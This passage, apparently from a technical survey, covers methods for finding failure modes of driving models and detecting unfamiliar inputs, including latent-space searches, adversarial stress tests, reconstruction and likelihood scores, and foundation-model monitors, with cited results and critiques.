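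The five final conditions must stay out of every step that fits something to data, including the calculation of the dataset spreads that scale the shifts. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes how a benchmark can go wrong when the data used to fit the detector include a class labelled OOD. The opposite mistake is to leave familiar images in the OOD set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that removing such images from 11 popular datasets reduced the share of OOD images that the best detectors wrongly accepted from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. In a driving test, brightly lit stretches of road in the night set could raise this share in the same way.

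Each frame needs two labels, one for whether its condition was absent from training and one for whether the model failed. A frame can reasonably be labeled a failure if the car leaves its lane within the next three seconds while the model is steering. The model should steer from the encoder means, so that sampling noise doesn't create a link between the sensitivity score and the error.

Driving the same routes in every condition removes much of the confounding from bends. The engineer can pick 200 places, record the car on the same path in dry daylight and in fog, and count how often the impact score is higher in fog. If fog makes no difference, the score should be higher in fog at 50% of the places, give or take 7 percentage points. To test whether high scores mark failures, the engineer can compare bends of similar sharpness within one condition. With 100 bends where the model failed and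 100 where it didn't, an AUROC of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.77, assuming one frame per bend.

The rival scores should include some that are very cheap:

- the size of the steering command
- the sum of the encoder standard deviations
- the Mahalanobis distance of the latent means from the training data
- the error in the reconstructed image
- the disagreement between the steering commands of five separately trained models

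Another useful test is to train a classifier on labeled latent vectors to separate familiar from unfamiliar ones, as Yu and colleagues did with crystals. This classifier can't serve as a monitor, because it was trained on examples of the unfamiliar inputs that a monitor has to discover. But if it can't separate fog from dry daylight either, the encoder has probably discarded the difference, and replacing the impact score with another latent score is unlikely to help.

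The experiment should be repeated with at least five training runs. The claim about errors would be seriously weakened if, in most of the five conditions, the AUROC within bends stayed below 0.6 or was no higher than that of the steering command or the encoder standard deviations. The claim about unfamiliar inputs would fail if the score rose in only about half of the paired places. It would also fail if the score rose reliably in fog but fell reliably at night, because neither an alarm for high scores nor an alarm for low scores would detect both conditions.

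## Searching for failures and confirming them

A high impact score shows that the steering depends on a latent dimension, not that the car will fail. To identify a failure mode, an engineer also has to find inputs on which the car fails, work out what they have in common, and reproduce the failure.

### From a sensitive dimension to a failure mode

The engineer first chooses a direction in the latent space. A single dimension is easiest to interpret, but a combination can have more effect. If one dimension changes the steering by 2° per unit and has a spread of 1 across the dataset, and another changes it by 1° per unit and has a spread of 2, moving either by one spread changes the steering by 2°. Moving both by 0.71 spreads covers the same overall distance, measured in spreads, but changes the steering by 2.8°.

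The best directions to search are those that shouldn't affect the steering, such as road wetness or sky brightness, because any large steering change along them is probably an error. The steering should change along other directions, such as one that sharpens a bend.

Then the engineer generates inputs along the direction. Feeding the altered latent vector directly to the controller is quickest, but the vector may be unrealistic, so a failure found this way still needs to be confirmed. Decoding the vector into an image and running the whole system on it gives stronger evidence. Testing in a simulator is better still, because the car's errors can build up as it drives.

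Take the earlier example in which dimension 7 turned out to represent a wet road. The engineer renders 200 places at several levels of wetness, lets the model drive and records every run in which the car leaves its lane. Suppose there are 30 such runs, and in 24 of them the car was facing a low sun. This grouping is still a guess, because anyone who compares 30 runs on enough features will find something that most of them share. To test it, the engineer picks 50 new places and replays each in four versions, with these made-up results:

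| Road | Sun | Failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | Low | 41 |
| Wet | High | 4 |
| Dry | Low | 3 |
| Dry | High | 1 |

The failures occur when the sun is low and the road is wet, perhaps because reflections hide the lane markings. Replaying the original 30 runs unchanged would have shown that the failures were repeatable, but not what caused them.

### Searching a latent space for difficult traffic signs

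In 2025, Speth, Jasper and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich automated much of this process in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. They tested traffic-sign classifiers instead of driving models. Their generator is a conditional VAE whose decoder receives the type of sign as well as the latent vector, so the 16 latent dimensions can represent other features, such as brightness, blur and size. The requested sign type also serves as the correct label, since the image should show that sign whatever the latent vector.

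They trained the VAE on about 39,000 images of 43 German signs. The search then works as follows:

1. Choose a sign and draw a random latent vector with every value between −1 and 1.
2. Decode the vector and run the classifier on the image.
3. Calculate how the classification loss changes with each latent dimension, and move every dimension by 0.05 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 20 times, keeping every dimension within 0.5 of its starting value.
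5. Decode the final vector and count a failure if the classifier picks the wrong sign.

Each step moves every dimension by the same amount, regardless of how much the classifier depends on it, so the method doesn't need a sensitivity ranking. The limit of 0.5 per dimension also allows a large total change. Moving 16 dimensions by 0.5 each shifts the vector a Euclidean distance of 2, while a typical starting vector is only about 2.3 from the centre of the latent space.

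| Classifier | Failures on random vectors | Failures after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, standard network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, more accurate network | 1.7% | 44.2% |
| Handwritten digits, standard network | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| Handwritten digits, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% |

Generating 86,000 sign images took about seven minutes. The standard network failed on 99.9% of the bicycle-crossing images but only 2.6% of the "no entry" images, which show a sign with a distinctive colour and shape. These rates measure how well the search works, not how often the classifier would fail on the road. The standard network misclassified about 11% of real test images.

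Some of the failures may be caused by the decoder rather than the classifier. If the decoder generates a sign that nobody could read, the classifier's wrong answer still counts as a failure. Speth and colleagues note that vectors far from the centre can produce unrealistic images, but they don't report how many of the failing images a person could identify. An engineer using this method should show a sample of the failing images to people who haven't seen the labels.

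### Recovering a planted fault

Speth and colleagues tested whether the failures could reveal their cause by deliberately introducing one. They gave wrong labels to images with bright borders, about 10% of the training set, and trained another classifier on the altered data. They then searched for images of the "no passing" sign on which this classifier failed and grouped the images' latent vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves stray points out.

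They also made a reference point for the fault by averaging the latent vectors of randomly generated images with bright borders. They measured each cluster's distance from this point as the largest difference in any single dimension between the cluster's centre and the reference. In the faulty classifier, a cluster of 385 images was 0.41 away, and its centre decoded to a sign with a bright surround. In the original classifier, all three clusters were more than 1.09 away.

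The fault therefore appeared as an identifiable region, but the test conditions were favourable. Speth and colleagues chose brightness because it had already shown up in clusters from the original classifier and the VAE encoded it. An engineer looking for an unknown fault would have no reference point and would have to inspect every cluster, including the faulty classifier's two others.

The search only slightly increased the share of images that showed the fault. For a classifier trained with 30% of its images mislabelled, about 1,000 of 2,000 random "no passing" images already had bright borders. The search raised this to about 1,200.

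The method can't find a fault that the VAE doesn't encode, or a failure region missing from the training data. It can therefore reveal failure modes in familiar conditions but is unsuitable for OOD ones. Speth and colleagues also tried CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but the VAE's images were so blurred that they didn't test a classifier on them. Street scenes contain much more detail than a single traffic sign, so blurring is likely to be a problem for driving models too.

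### Searching for plausible detection errors

Generating object detections instead of images avoids the blurring. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a conditional VAE to imitate an object detector's mistakes, including missed objects, false detections and wrong positions or speeds. They then searched its latent space for mistakes that would make a planner's path collide with another road user.

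For each scene, the VAE gives every latent value a mean and a standard deviation, which describe the errors the detector is likely to make there. The search can move each value by at most one, two or three of its standard deviations. Using standard deviations this way is sensible because the limit keeps the errors plausible and doesn't require comparing the importance of different dimensions.

With the most likely errors for the BEVFormer detector, 3.36% of planned paths led to a collision. The search raised this to 4.47% with a limit of one standard deviation, and by 85% to 6.20% with a limit of three. The errors behind the successful attacks were similar in size to the detector's real errors or smaller. Many of them made the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic.

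Hanselmann and colleagues used a simple planner that they trained for the purpose. It planned three seconds ahead in recorded scenes and did not drive a car. Their search looks only for collisions and requires a planner that takes a list of detected objects as input, whereas many end-to-end planners pass internal features from one stage to the next.

### Rare collisions of a commercial truck planner

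Commercial planners fail much less often, which makes failures harder to find. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck planner in a simulated scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. At every time step, they added an error to the other vehicle's perceived position. The errors followed a bell curve that widened with distance. For a vehicle 50 m ahead, the standard deviation along the road was 2 m.

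In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the other vehicle. If the runs were independent, the true collision rate is probably below 0.15% (roughly three divided by the number of runs). Warner and colleagues therefore tried two methods that search for collisions.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Here the program chooses the position errors. It receives more reward for likely errors than for unlikely ones, and a penalty if the run ends without a collision. The penalty grows with the closest distance between the vehicles, so the program can learn from near misses as well as collisions. After training, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision.

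Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) starts with 500 random sequences of errors and keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together. It trains a diffusion model on those sequences. A diffusion model is a generator that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step. DiFS then draws new sequences from the model and repeats the selection. Nine of the 300 final runs ended in a collision. Four were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

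AST found far more collisions, but under much less likely errors. Its sequences had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS, whose average was close to that of random runs. If these are natural logarithms and the sequences are about equally long, a typical AST sequence is about 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely than a typical DiFS sequence. The 94.6% is therefore almost useless for estimating how often the truck would crash.

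### Recurring patterns in the position errors

Warner and colleagues applied PCA to 300 collisions from AST, treating each one as a list of position errors over time. They used K-means to group the results into three clusters, then converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". The components had their largest values just before the collision, which suggests that accurate perception matters most at that point.

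These directions lie in the errors added to the truck's input, not in the planner's latent space, because Warner and colleagues treated the planner as a black box. They can show which mistakes about another vehicle's position lead to a crash, but not which of the planner's internal features are responsible.

They concluded that errors along the road affected the outcome more than sideways errors, because the errors along the road varied more between collisions. This doesn't follow. If a collision happened only when the truck perceived the other vehicle 0.5 m too far to the left, that error would be present in every collision and wouldn't vary. To measure the effect, they would have to remove each kind of error in turn and replay the run.

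A component can also reflect a tendency of the search program. The eigenfailures included a shift to the right before the collision, although Warner and colleagues say that only the shift to the left was needed. An engineer who assumed the whole pattern mattered might investigate a sensor fault that has nothing to do with the crash.

To test whether the failures also occurred at other cut-in distances, the researchers ran the trained AST program with the distance increased and then reduced by 5 m. All 100 runs at each distance ended in a collision. But the program can adjust its errors to the new situation, so these runs don't show that a fixed pattern of errors would cause collisions at those distances. Warner and colleagues report that the eigenfailures, which are fixed, reproduced collisions in every scenario tested, but they don't say how many scenarios or runs there were. Replaying the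 same errors in shuffled order would show whether the pattern matters or whether any errors of that size would cause a crash.

Warner and colleagues acknowledge that AST is prone to mode collapse, in which the search keeps finding one kind of failure and misses others. This is unrelated to posterior collapse. The three K-means groups don't rule out mode collapse, because K-means divides any data into as many groups as the user requests. DiFS found more varied collisions, but the PCA results come only from AST. They also call for training on a larger variety of scenarios to prevent overfitting, since both methods learned from a single cut-in scenario. They did not test whether the failures would occur outside the simulator.

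### Testing named conditions

The alternative is to list the conditions that might cause trouble and test them systematically. Mallak and Maalouf varied the scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user, and grouped the tests by how many of these differed from the training conditions. For a model trained from scratch on single images, the success rate fell most with the first change, from 100% of runs under the training conditions to 63%, then to 56% with two changes and 49% with three.

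Models that used features from large pretrained image networks behaved quite differently. The best, built on a network called BLIP-2, succeeded in 88% to 90% of runs whether one, two or three things had changed. A list of dangerous conditions for one driving model may therefore be wrong for another. (BLIP-2 took more than two seconds per image, far too slow for driving, but faster networks also stayed above 80%.)

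*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026) examines a narrower task in more detail. In CARLA, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph while five object detectors try to detect the sign. The test requires their average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, the distance it needs to stop comfortably on a dry road. The paper uses "sensitivity" to mean disagreement between the detectors, not output sensitivity.

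The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and other obstructions, such as trees and graffiti. Fog and a low sun had a larger effect than the other weather conditions. But even in clear weather, a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign kept the average confidence near zero at the stopping distance. The average confidence passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 m of the sign.

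With the same ambulance in rain at night, confidence rose to 0.68, fell back to 0.55 as the car got closer, and then recovered. A test at one distance would have missed this drop, which could lead a car to start braking and then release the brakes.

Some failures didn't increase disagreement between the detectors. When Vassilev and colleagues altered the colour, contrast and texture of the sign in clear weather, average confidence fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 m, and the detectors agreed more closely than before because they were all missing the sign.

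The stopping distance also makes the results for rain look better than they should. Vassilev and colleagues calculate it as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the distance is about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). But they kept the dry distance in every test, so a rainy scenario could pass even though the car recognized the sign too late to stop.

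### What each approach can find

| Approach | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching an image model's latent space | Combinations of brightness, blur and size that nobody thought to list | Anything the model can't draw, including conditions absent from its training data |
| Searching for perception errors | Sequences of errors whose timing causes a collision | Errors that the search can't produce, such as an undetected vehicle in the truck tests |
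| Testing named conditions | How often the system fails at night or in fog, including when the training data had neither | Conditions not on the list and values between the levels tested |

A search over position errors would not have produced the scenario with an ambulance parked in front of the stop sign, and a list of weather conditions would not include a perceived position that drifts left just before another vehicle cuts in. Lists also grow quickly, since adding one more condition with three levels would turn the 972 scenarios into 2,916.

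Named conditions are the best place to start looking for OOD failures, because a simulator can produce night scenes even if the training data has none. A latent-space search is more useful afterwards, for finding the combinations that cause the most trouble within conditions the generative model has learned. Any failure it finds must then be named and replayed, as in the wet-road example.

### Training more often on rare scenes

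Once engineers have confirmed a failure mode, they can collect more data on it and retrain the model. Mallak and Maalouf found that the choice of data can matter as much as the amount. In their tests, average success in unfamiliar conditions was 11.8 percentage points higher with 14 recorded drives than with 5, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. With 5 summer drives, the model reached 52.4%, and increasing the number to 14 added only 4.8 points.

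Adding a new driving condition to the training data can improve a model's performance in unexpected conditions and reduce it in others. Adding rural night drives to rural day drives raised the BLIP-2 model's success on urban roads in daylight from 60.6% to 70.1%. Then adding urban day drives reduced its success on snowy rural roads from 99.4% to 94.1%. Tests after retraining should therefore cover all the conditions tested before, not only the one the model failed.

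Amini and colleagues proposed a way to rebalance existing data without naming any conditions. Their 2018 method uses the VAE's latent dimensions to find rare images and trains on them more often. For every dimension, it makes a histogram of the values across the training set. The chance of selecting an image x is then proportional to

W(x) = product over all dimensions of 1 / (Q + α)

where Q is the share of training images in the same histogram bin as x for that dimension, and α is a constant that limits the preference for rare images. For example, let two images differ in only one dimension, where 40% of the training set shares the first image's bin and 2% shares the second's. With α = 0.01, the rarer image is about 14 times as likely to be selected (0.41 / 0.03). With α = 1, it is only 1.4 times as likely.

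The encoder changes during training, so the method encodes the whole dataset again at every epoch (one round of training), updates the histograms and draws a new selection. Amini and colleagues selected half the images each time. The loss on the original, unrebalanced distribution of images reached its minimum after about half as many iterations as with ordinary sampling.

The saving in computing time is smaller than that, because encoding every image at every epoch also takes time. The result also doesn't show that half the data is enough, since the selection changes and the model may see many more than half of the images during training. The comparison uses training loss, which doesn't show whether the car drives better in rare scenes.

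The method treats each dimension separately, so it can overlook rare combinations. If 30% of images show a wet road and 20% a low sun, the formula treats the combination as 6% of the data, even if the true figure is 0.5%. It would then give too little weight to the images that the model in the earlier example needed. Conversely, it can give too much weight to images that are unusual in several dimensions. An image that is 14 times as likely to be selected in each of three dimensions is about 2,700 times as likely to be selected overall, and some of these images will show camera faults rather than useful scenes.

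In 2024, Bairouk and colleagues proposed using impact scores to choose examples for retraining, but they did not test the idea. Their labels are the human driver's steering commands, which the car records automatically, so choosing examples this way would save little labelling work. It could still help a team decide which recordings to keep or which roads to drive again.

An engineer could test the proposal by training a model on part of the Boston recordings, then adding 10,000 frames chosen in one of four ways: by impact score, by Amini and colleagues' formula, by the size of the steering command or at random. The engineer would train the model five times with each selection, then compare the errors on drives excluded from all four. If the impact score did no better than the size of the steering command, it would probably just be choosing frames from bends in the road.

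## Detecting unfamiliar images one at a time

If a driving model contains a VAE, an obvious way to detect an unfamiliar image is to check how well the VAE reconstructs it. A VAE trained only on images of dry roads in daylight should reconstruct other scenes poorly.

### The 2018 reconstruction score

Amini and colleagues built a novelty score on this idea. The monitor encodes the image, draws 20 latent vectors from the encoder's bell curves and decodes each one. For every pixel, it calculates the mean m and the standard deviation s of the 20 decoded values. The score is

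D = average over all pixels of |x − m| / s

where x is the pixel's value in the camera image. Dividing by s makes an error count for less where the decoded images disagree with one another. Here is an invented example with three pixels.

| Pixel | Camera image (x) | Decoded mean (m) | Decoded standard deviation (s) | Error divided by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a passing car | 60 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
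| Roadside snow | 100 | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| Road surface | 126 | 120 | 1 | 6 |

The score is 3, the average of the last column. The road surface has the smallest error but contributes two thirds of the total, because the decoder produced nearly the same value there every time.

If s were 0.1 for the road-surface pixel, its ratio would be 60 and the score would be 21. A few pixels with almost no spread can therefore dominate the score. The horizontal axis of Amini and colleagues' histogram runs to 10⁸, which suggests that this happened in their results, unless they plotted the score on another scale. Setting a minimum value for s would prevent it.

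They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on the training images. With a model trained only on daytime driving, 97% of night frames scored above the threshold, as did every frame from a camera with incorrect white balance. They don't report how many new daytime frames scored above it. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that *SelfOracle*, a later monitor that also relies on reconstruction, had a false-alarm rate of 10% with a threshold meant to produce 5%, and 5% with one meant to produce 1%.

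Night and a faulty white balance are easy to detect because they change almost every pixel. Average brightness would probably have been enough to detect most of the night frames without a VAE. A small object is much harder to detect. Suppose the ratio averages 3 over an ordinary image of 66 by 200 pixels, and a lost tyre covers 100 of those pixels with a ratio of 15. The score rises from 3.00 to 3.09, which is probably less than the difference between two ordinary stretches of road.

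An unfamiliar kind of road can also be harder to detect than bad weather. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) trained a VAE on 8,413 images of sunny highways, then tested whether it could detect the same kind of highway with artificial fog, and 488 images of city streets. The city streets were harder to detect, although a junction is more dangerous than light fog for a planner that has only driven on highways.

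Amini and colleagues didn't test whether the score was higher on frames with large steering errors. They compared the encoder's uncertainty about the steering dimension, which averaged 0.017 on the worst predictions and 0.00093 on the best. But this uncertainty also grew with the sharpness of the turn, so bends could explain the difference, just as they could explain the impact-score comparison. The test of *SelfOracle* was more relevant because the system's task was to predict misbehaviour. Its score showed signs of trouble up to 60 frames, or about six seconds, in advance.

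### Unfamiliar images that reconstruct well

The method assumes that a network trained to reconstruct familiar images will reconstruct unfamiliar ones less accurately. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail completely.

PCA is the simplest case. Suppose the training points lie on the line from (1, 1) to (5, 5). PCA with one principal component stores only the position along that line. It reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, although that point is far from all the data. It reconstructs (3, 4), which is much closer to the data, as (3.5, 3.5), so (3, 4) gets the higher novelty score.

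Neural networks can behave in the same way. Many use units whose output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear and may still reconstruct points that lie in the right direction.

Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with two latent dimensions on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched the latent space for unfamiliar images that it would reconstruct well. One point outside the region of the training data decoded to a shape that wasn't any of the three digits. The autoencoder reconstructed this shape with a loss of 0.014, while the lowest loss on any training image was 8.47. In a second network, trained on 0s and 1s, a point between the two digits decoded to a mixture of both. The network reconstructed the mixture with a loss of 0.022, while its lowest loss on any training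 image was 1.61.

These images came from the decoder itself, so the results prove that blind spots exist but don't show how often a real image would fall into one. Some random seeds produced no blind spots that were easy to find, and in some runs a blind spot disappeared after one epoch and returned in the next. Good results on familiar validation images therefore don't rule out blind spots. A better check is to search for them by starting from latent vectors outside the training range and using gradient descent to lower their reconstruction loss. If the decoded images include clear pictures of things that were never in the training data, the monitor would miss those things.

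Mistakes in the training data can create blind spots too. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, found that if a few outliers remain in the training set, the autoencoder reconstructs them better as training continues. If a team leaves some frames from a dirty lens in its training data, its monitor may accept similar frames as normal.

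One remedy is to measure how far an image's latent vector lies from those of the training data, as well as how well the autoencoder reconstructs the image. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, added the Mahalanobis distance in latent space to the reconstruction error, which often improved detection. This distance would catch the point (100, 100), whose latent value is far outside the usual range.

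It wouldn't catch an unfamiliar image that the encoder places among the familiar ones, which Bouman and Heskes also observed. In the earlier roadworks example, where the latent vector looks ordinary, the reconstruction would lack the temporary yellow lines, and the error on those pixels could reveal them. The two measures fail on different images, which is a good reason to use both.

### Unfamiliar images with a high likelihood

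A generative model can also assign each image a likelihood, which is the probability density of that image under the model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on, so flagging images with a low likelihood can miss the unfamiliar ones.

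The researchers trained Glow, a type of network called a normalizing flow that can calculate likelihoods exactly, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new photographs of animals and vehicles and on photographs of house numbers. The new animal and vehicle photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model assigned a house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a new animal or vehicle photograph.

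VAEs and a third type of generative model had the same fault. Glow had it throughout training, so stopping earlier wouldn't have helped. Flagging images with high likelihood instead of low wouldn't help either, since a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers.

The problem is worst when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, as *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains. If F is the distribution of familiar images, U that of unfamiliar ones and M the model, then

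average log-likelihood of F − average log-likelihood of U = KL(U, M) − KL(F, M) + H(U) − H(F)

Here KL is the divergence of the first distribution from the second, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. The detector works on average if the left side is positive.

For example, the familiar data could be single numbers from a standard normal distribution that the model fits exactly, and the unfamiliar numbers could also centre on zero but have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Then KL(U, M) is 1.81, KL(F, M) is 0 and the entropy difference is −2.30, so the total is −0.50. The unfamiliar numbers are more likely on average under the model, even though it fits the familiar data perfectly. Fog could have this effect on a driving monitor because it smooths the picture, but the highway VAE evidently still detected fog more easily than city streets.

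Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) responded to their own finding in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* by testing whether an image's likelihood is typical. If an image has 1,000 independent standard normal values, the most likely image has every value at zero. But the sum of the squared values falls between 900 and 1,100 about 97% of the time, so an image of zeros almost never occurs. A typicality test therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. This caught several of the difficult cases, but it can't catch an unfamiliar image whose likelihood is typical.

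Other researchers divided the likelihood by that of a second, more general model, or corrected it for how well the image compresses. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) asked why a model never generates the house numbers to which it assigns such high likelihoods. They argue that a region can have a very high density but be so thin that it holds almost no probability. They estimate how many independent directions an image could vary in under the model, and combine this number with the likelihood. Researchers have not agreed on the underlying cause, which *Resultant* (2024) describes as unresolved.

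The correction in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) raises doubts about whether the likelihood is needed. It compares each image with stored training images, using features from a large pretrained network, and adds more noise the less similar the image is. A flow then calculates the noisy image's likelihood. This method ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones on all ten pairs of datasets, but it worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. In that test, all the information about the image's content must have come from the pretrained features, through the amount of noise.

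### Distance and density in pretrained features

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) hypothesizes that density fails because it is computed on pixels, and that it works better on features a network has learned. The most thorough test of such features for driving is *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, British Machine Vision Conference, 2025).

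A vision foundation model is a network trained on a very large and varied collection of images so that many tasks can reuse its features. Keser and colleagues tested four of these models. CLIP learned to match images with text, DINO and DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Grounding DINO finds objects that match a description. From each model, the researchers used only the image features, a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers per image. The monitor needs no access to the driving model and no examples of unfamiliar images.

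They fitted five different scores to the features of the training images in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes:

- the average cosine similarity to every training image, which compares the direction of two feature lists and ignores their length
- the cosine similarity to the average of the training images, which takes one comparison per frame instead of thousands
- a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data
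- a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell curves
- a normalizing flow, the same kind of model that failed on pixels

The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images each model missed when using a normalizing flow, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Keser and colleagues reported two versions of each model in detail, and the table includes one of them.

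| Change from the training images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects lying on the road | 16% | 37% | 59% | 46% |
| Objects painted in by a generative model | 2% | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| Artificial rain | 0% | 4% | 0% | 35% |
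| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 35% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |

Grounding DINO did best overall, but it missed about a third of the real rain images while catching all the artificial ones. Keser and colleagues point out that the artificial rain looks like a disturbance on the lens, whereas the real rain changes the scene. A team that tested only on artificial rain would have greatly overestimated how well its monitor detects real rain.

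DINOv2 did poorly at detecting fog, perhaps because its features change little with the weather. Fröhling (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Embedding Space of the DINOv2 Vision Transformer*, found that weather effects moved the features of a small DINOv2 model less than noise or blur did on ordinary photographs. That stability helps a network recognize a car in fog, but it makes the fog itself harder for a monitor to detect.

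The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of features. Grounding DINO missed 2% of the painted-in objects with a flow, 58% with a Gaussian mixture and 83% with average similarity. The score affected CLIP less, and on real objects CLIP did better with a mixture (23% missed) than with a flow (37%).

Keser and colleagues also ran seven existing OOD scores on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Most performed close to chance on objects. GradNorm, the gradient-based score tested earlier on image classifiers, had an AUROC of 0.98 on dense artificial fog and 0.99 on artificial rain, but only 0.45 on painted-in objects. Grounding DINO had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all three. On real objects, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.80 and Grounding DINO's was 0.95.

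Pretraining on a larger variety of images helped mainly with objects. With a ResNet-50 network and a Gaussian mixture, the foundation model's AUROC on real objects was 0.90, compared with 0.76 for a version trained on ImageNet. On dense fog, the ImageNet version did better, with 0.92 compared with 0.85 for the foundation model.

Performance is likely to be lower on the road, for two reasons. First, Keser and colleagues tried 19 versions of the four models with five scores each, and the detailed tables show the versions that did best on the test images. An engineer who doesn't know which unfamiliar scenes will come can't choose a version that way. Second, the monitors may have detected something other than the intended change. The images with real objects come from a different collection than the familiar ones, so the monitors could have responded to a difference in camera or streets. Painting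 an object into an image can also leave traces that a monitor might detect. An engineer could check for this by painting ordinary cars into Cityscapes images and counting how many of the images the monitor flags.

### Whether the flagged images were the ones with errors

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the score identifies images on which a perception network does badly. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, rather than an object detector or a planner, on images of Indian roads, and used Grounding DINO with a flow to discard the least familiar images. For each class, they divided the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover, then averaged the results over the classes.

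| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Discarding images at random would leave these figures roughly unchanged, so the score was related to errors. But the relation looks weak for use as an alarm. Rejecting a quarter of all images improved the overlap by only about one percentage point, and rejecting three quarters improved it by four to six. Average accuracy fell slightly for two of the three networks when the share of images kept dropped from 50% to 25%.

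Part of the gain could also come from what the images show. If the unfamiliar images contain more rickshaws and crowded junctions, the remaining images are easier, and counting vehicles might sort the images just as well. Keser and colleagues don't compare the score with such a count or with the segmentation network's own confidence. They also don't report how many of the worst images the monitor flagged, which an engineer would need to know before letting it stop a car.

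### Detection guided by text

The monitors described so far can report that an image is unfamiliar but not that it is dark or foggy. CLIP makes it possible to report such conditions because it places images and sentences in the same feature space, where a picture of a dark road should be close to the sentence "a road at night". *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Jhong and colleagues, 2024) uses this shared space to let a person describe what the monitor should look for.

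Their method works as follows:

1. Write several sentences about normal driving scenes, abnormal ones or both.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence. The resulting list of similarities describes the image.
3. Average these lists over half of the familiar images.
4. Measure how far the lists for the other half are from this average, and fit a curve to the distances.
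5. Flag a new image if its distance is beyond a chosen point on the curve, such as the 90th percentile.

In an invented example, the sentences are "a clear road by day", "a road at night" and "a road in heavy rain". A daytime image might have similarities of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.21 to these sentences, and a night image might have 0.22, 0.29 and 0.21. An engineer comparing the two lists can see that the second value has risen. The alarm uses only the distance, so this information is lost unless the monitor also records the list.

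Mao and colleagues treated a CARLA town at clear noon as familiar and tested ten changes, including weather, blur and noise. They report F1, which combines precision and recall. Half of the test images were unfamiliar, so a monitor that flags every image would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7. The table shows five of the changes and the average over all ten.

| Change | Sentences about abnormal scenes | ResNet-50 features | *SelfOracle* | VAE features |
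|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 67.1 | 66.6 | 88.0 | 62.9 |
| Fog | 69.2 | 82.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| Snow | 88.3 | 78.3 | 88.7 | 79.9 |
| Night | 94.4 | 95.6 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
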